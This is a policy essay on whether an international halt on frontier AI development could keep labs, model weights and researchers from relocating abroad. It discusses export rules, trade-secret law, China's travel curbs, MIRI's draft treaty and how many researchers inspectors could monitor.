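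Some readers doubted that the government would be so protective, since it has let Nvidia sell chips to China. The writer considered this weak evidence that the government would be more permissive, but replied that chip sales earn money for American companies, whereas a departing lab would take its profits abroad and might never return. Another reader doubted that export rules cover weights at all. The government wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the largest closed models, but dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A president could bring the rule back, but a company that had already moved its weights might not have broken any law.

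The fourth step is weakest in what it claims about memory. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI without its code or weights and caught up in about three years, so memory can be enough for people who can also get chips and money. The founders got both in the United States, but a lab rebuilt abroad might get neither. Redwood Research's conclusion therefore depends much more on controlling chips and banks than on limits to what people remember.

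### Drawing in a lab piece by piece

In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and some Europeans suggested that the company move to Europe. Anton Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that this wouldn't work, because frontier developers are "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into use, while Europe's public supercomputing programme had roughly 57,000 AI chips. The company was also preparing to sell shares in New York, and investors elsewhere couldn't have offered as much. Leicht thought that even a public invitation would do harm, because Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid more punishment.

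Leicht recommends a slower approach, in which allied democracies try to attract a sizeable minority of the American companies' compute and business. Governments could sign long contracts to use the models and invest pension and sovereign wealth funds. They could also relax copyright rules for training, let data centres build their own power plants, and offer tax rates that compete with American ones. Leicht suggests starting with Canada and Europe, and would present the plan to Washington as buying American. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to bring a substantial backlash. Leicht's plan would probably alarm the government less, because he wants the companies to stay American while expanding abroad.

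Leicht intends his plan as a safeguard against bad American policy, not as a way to avoid an agreement. But it would matter if the host country later refused to join one, because the country would already have data centres and an experienced team that had worked together, and nobody would need to emigrate. Although the American government could still cut off new chips and the parent company's files, governments negotiating an agreement would have a reason to include every country that hosts a large branch of a frontier lab, even if it has no frontier company of its own.

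### Rules that already apply to staff

Trade-secret law works best against people who take files. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them to a personal account while setting up a company in China. Google found out in December 2023, about a year and a half after he began, and the FBI could arrest him because he was still in California. If he had emigrated with only his memories, prosecutors would have had no uploads as evidence and might not have been able to put him on trial. US federal law also forbids judges to bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know.

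A non-compete clause keeps someone away from competitors for a fixed time, so nobody has to establish what they remember. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using such clauses for some of its British staff and paying them not to work for up to a year. In a race between labs, a year's wait makes a researcher's knowledge of training methods much less valuable. During a halt, that knowledge would keep most of its value. These clauses are also private contracts, which a court in an unfriendly host country could ignore. California, where most of the leading American labs are, doesn't enforce them.

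Export rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with most foreigners inside the United States. Military technology rules work similarly. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, partly for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from a military drone project. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

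Governments have had less success with knowledge that is already spreading. Scher and colleagues note that the United States treated encryption as a military technology until 1996. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, got around the export restrictions by publishing its source code as a book. Much of the know-how in a training run is also hard to control, because the export rules exempt published research. A government would have to restrict publication before it could restrict that know-how.

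### China's limits on travel

China has gone furthest in restricting the people themselves. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, from unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, senior researchers had to hand their passports to their employers. China has long held the passports of academics and state-company managers, but extending such controls to private AI companies is new, according to Fortune (2026). By late September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a later Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*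 (2026).

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in 2025. In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned two of its founders to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). China then blocked the sale, worth up to $2.5 billion, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the companies unwound the deal. The founders already lived abroad, so Chinese officials could hold them only because they came back.

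Since 15 September 2026, a new regulation has also given the government a formal power to stop people at the border. According to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), ministries may bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, stress that the person must have committed a violation and that their occupation or employer is not enough. The travel approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore have some other basis, since they apply to people nobody has accused of anything.

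The regulation's effect is still unclear. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), said its categories "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Timewell (2026), a consultancy's column, found no reported use of the technology provision by 6 November. Separate rules on foreign investment, in force since July, may matter as much. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, they restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, or training people across borders, in connection with prohibited exports.

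Travel limits can also backfire. Bloomberg's report, as InternetUA summarises it, suggests that ambitious Chinese specialists may have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers. Those who left early would know less, but DeepSeek built its team largely from early-career people.

### The draft treaty's rules for researchers

Unlike any of these rules, MIRI's draft agreement would ban certain help wherever the helper is. Member states could not assist, encourage or share banned research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. MIRI wants researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement to remain at risk of arrest. It also wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries, as the United States already does for staff at some research offices.

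The United States has tried a similar rule for chips. In October 2022 it required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, equipment makers were pulling American staff out of those factories. The rule worked quickly because the people it covered had citizenship, careers and often homes they didn't want to lose.

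Someone with less to lose, or with stronger convictions, might ignore it. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, asked the US government for permission to speak at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in 2019. It refused, and he went anyway. The FBI arrested him when he flew to Los Angeles that November, and a judge sentenced him to more than five years in prison. His lawyers said he had told the audience only what anyone could find online. Governments can punish someone for sharing knowledge abroad, but they usually have to wait until that person enters a country that will arrest them. If nearly every country joined the agreement, an emigrant researcher could hardly travel anywhere without risking arrest.

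To check that members were complying, the United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, with the person's own government allowed to observe. Officials would track where these people worked, and inspectors from both countries would be stationed in high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs. Scher and colleagues also expect a legal ban to deter many researchers even if enforcement were weak, because they think most are law-abiding and want a normal job.

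The draft gives strong protection to whistleblowers. Members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their family, and offer them asylum. Confidentiality agreements that got in the way would be void. This makes secrets harder to keep as a group grows. If each member of a secret project had a chance p of reporting it in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one of n people would do so is

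1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent for a team of 20 and 78 percent for a team of 150. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so the actual chances are probably lower. The protection also does little against a lab that operates openly in a country outside the agreement, although some of its staff might leave if offered asylum.

Finally, MIRI would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make it more expensive for an outside lab to hire them. The proposal is modeled on the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994 and gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian projects. Paying 5,000 people $350,000 a year, about what a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns, would cost $1.75 billion a year. That is less than a twentieth of Anthropic's current annualized spending on compute. But the Soviet scientists were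 often short of money, whereas many of the most experienced people at American labs are already rich. If they left, it would more likely be to keep building frontier models, and a grant for other work wouldn't change that.

### Freedom to leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, gives everyone the right to leave any country. Governments can restrict that right for national security, but only by law and only where necessary. In 1981, the US Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents abroad. Agee had already done harm, so stopping an engineer from leaving because of what they might do with an ordinary professional skill would be much harder to defend.

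MIRI seems to have noticed the problem. An earlier version of its draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, provided for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", but the later version mentions only their employment. The later version punishes banned work and doesn't forbid anyone to emigrate. The drawback is that governments could act only after someone had at least agreed to help the outside lab.

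The two leading members would also treat researchers differently, since China already stops some of them at the border and the United States probably couldn't. The draft forbids governments to restrict whistleblowers' movement in retaliation. But under China's new regulation, officials needn't tell someone why they can't leave if the reason might affect national security, so inspectors would struggle to tell whether a travel ban was meant to protect technology or silence a whistleblower.

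### What would count as banned research?

The earlier draft restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models, including optimisers and data selection, that would make the models more capable or more efficient. On that wording, the engineers who sped up Solar Open's training by correcting its number formats would have been doing restricted research. The later draft covers only methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. That would probably exclude the Solar Open engineers' work, but it leaves a lot to officials' judgement, and a method's importance can be hard to judge early on. In 2017, nobody knew how much the transformer would change AI.

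MIRI's proposal would also let the agreement's technical body change the limits on research immediately where delay would be a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected. A researcher could start a project legally and find it banned a month later. A host outside the agreement could benefit from that uncertainty by offering to let researchers continue their work.

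An even bigger gap concerns know-how that isn't new. An outlawed lab would mostly need people who could run a large cluster, choose data and recognise a failing run, all of which they could do with published methods. The draft's research article is about improvements, so teaching a foreign team to repeat an old training method might be legal, unless governments treated it as help towards the banned work the team meant to do next. The caps on training runs wouldn't settle this, because they bind only member states and whoever is in their jurisdiction. Member governments would have to separately ban help with large training runs abroad. That ban would be much easier to define, because they could specify a number of operations.

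### How many people would governments have to follow?

Scher and colleagues give rough sizes for several groups. Suppose inspectors interviewed everyone in a group twice a year, and each interviewer could prepare for and conduct 200 interviews a year.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds (500 here) | 5 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
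| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |

Tracking the first three groups looks feasible. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has about 2,500 staff in all. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the chip companies instead of their employees, because a few defectors couldn't build a chip factory. They estimate that millions or tens of millions more people have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is too many to interview.

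A short list works only if it names the people an outside lab needs. The veterans who founded Anthropic and Mistral would have been on it. Most of the graduates who joined DeepSeek in 2023 would not, though some might have been among the conference-goers. The interviewers could not reach the host country's own engineers at all, and a single veteran who left anyway could spend the next few years teaching them.
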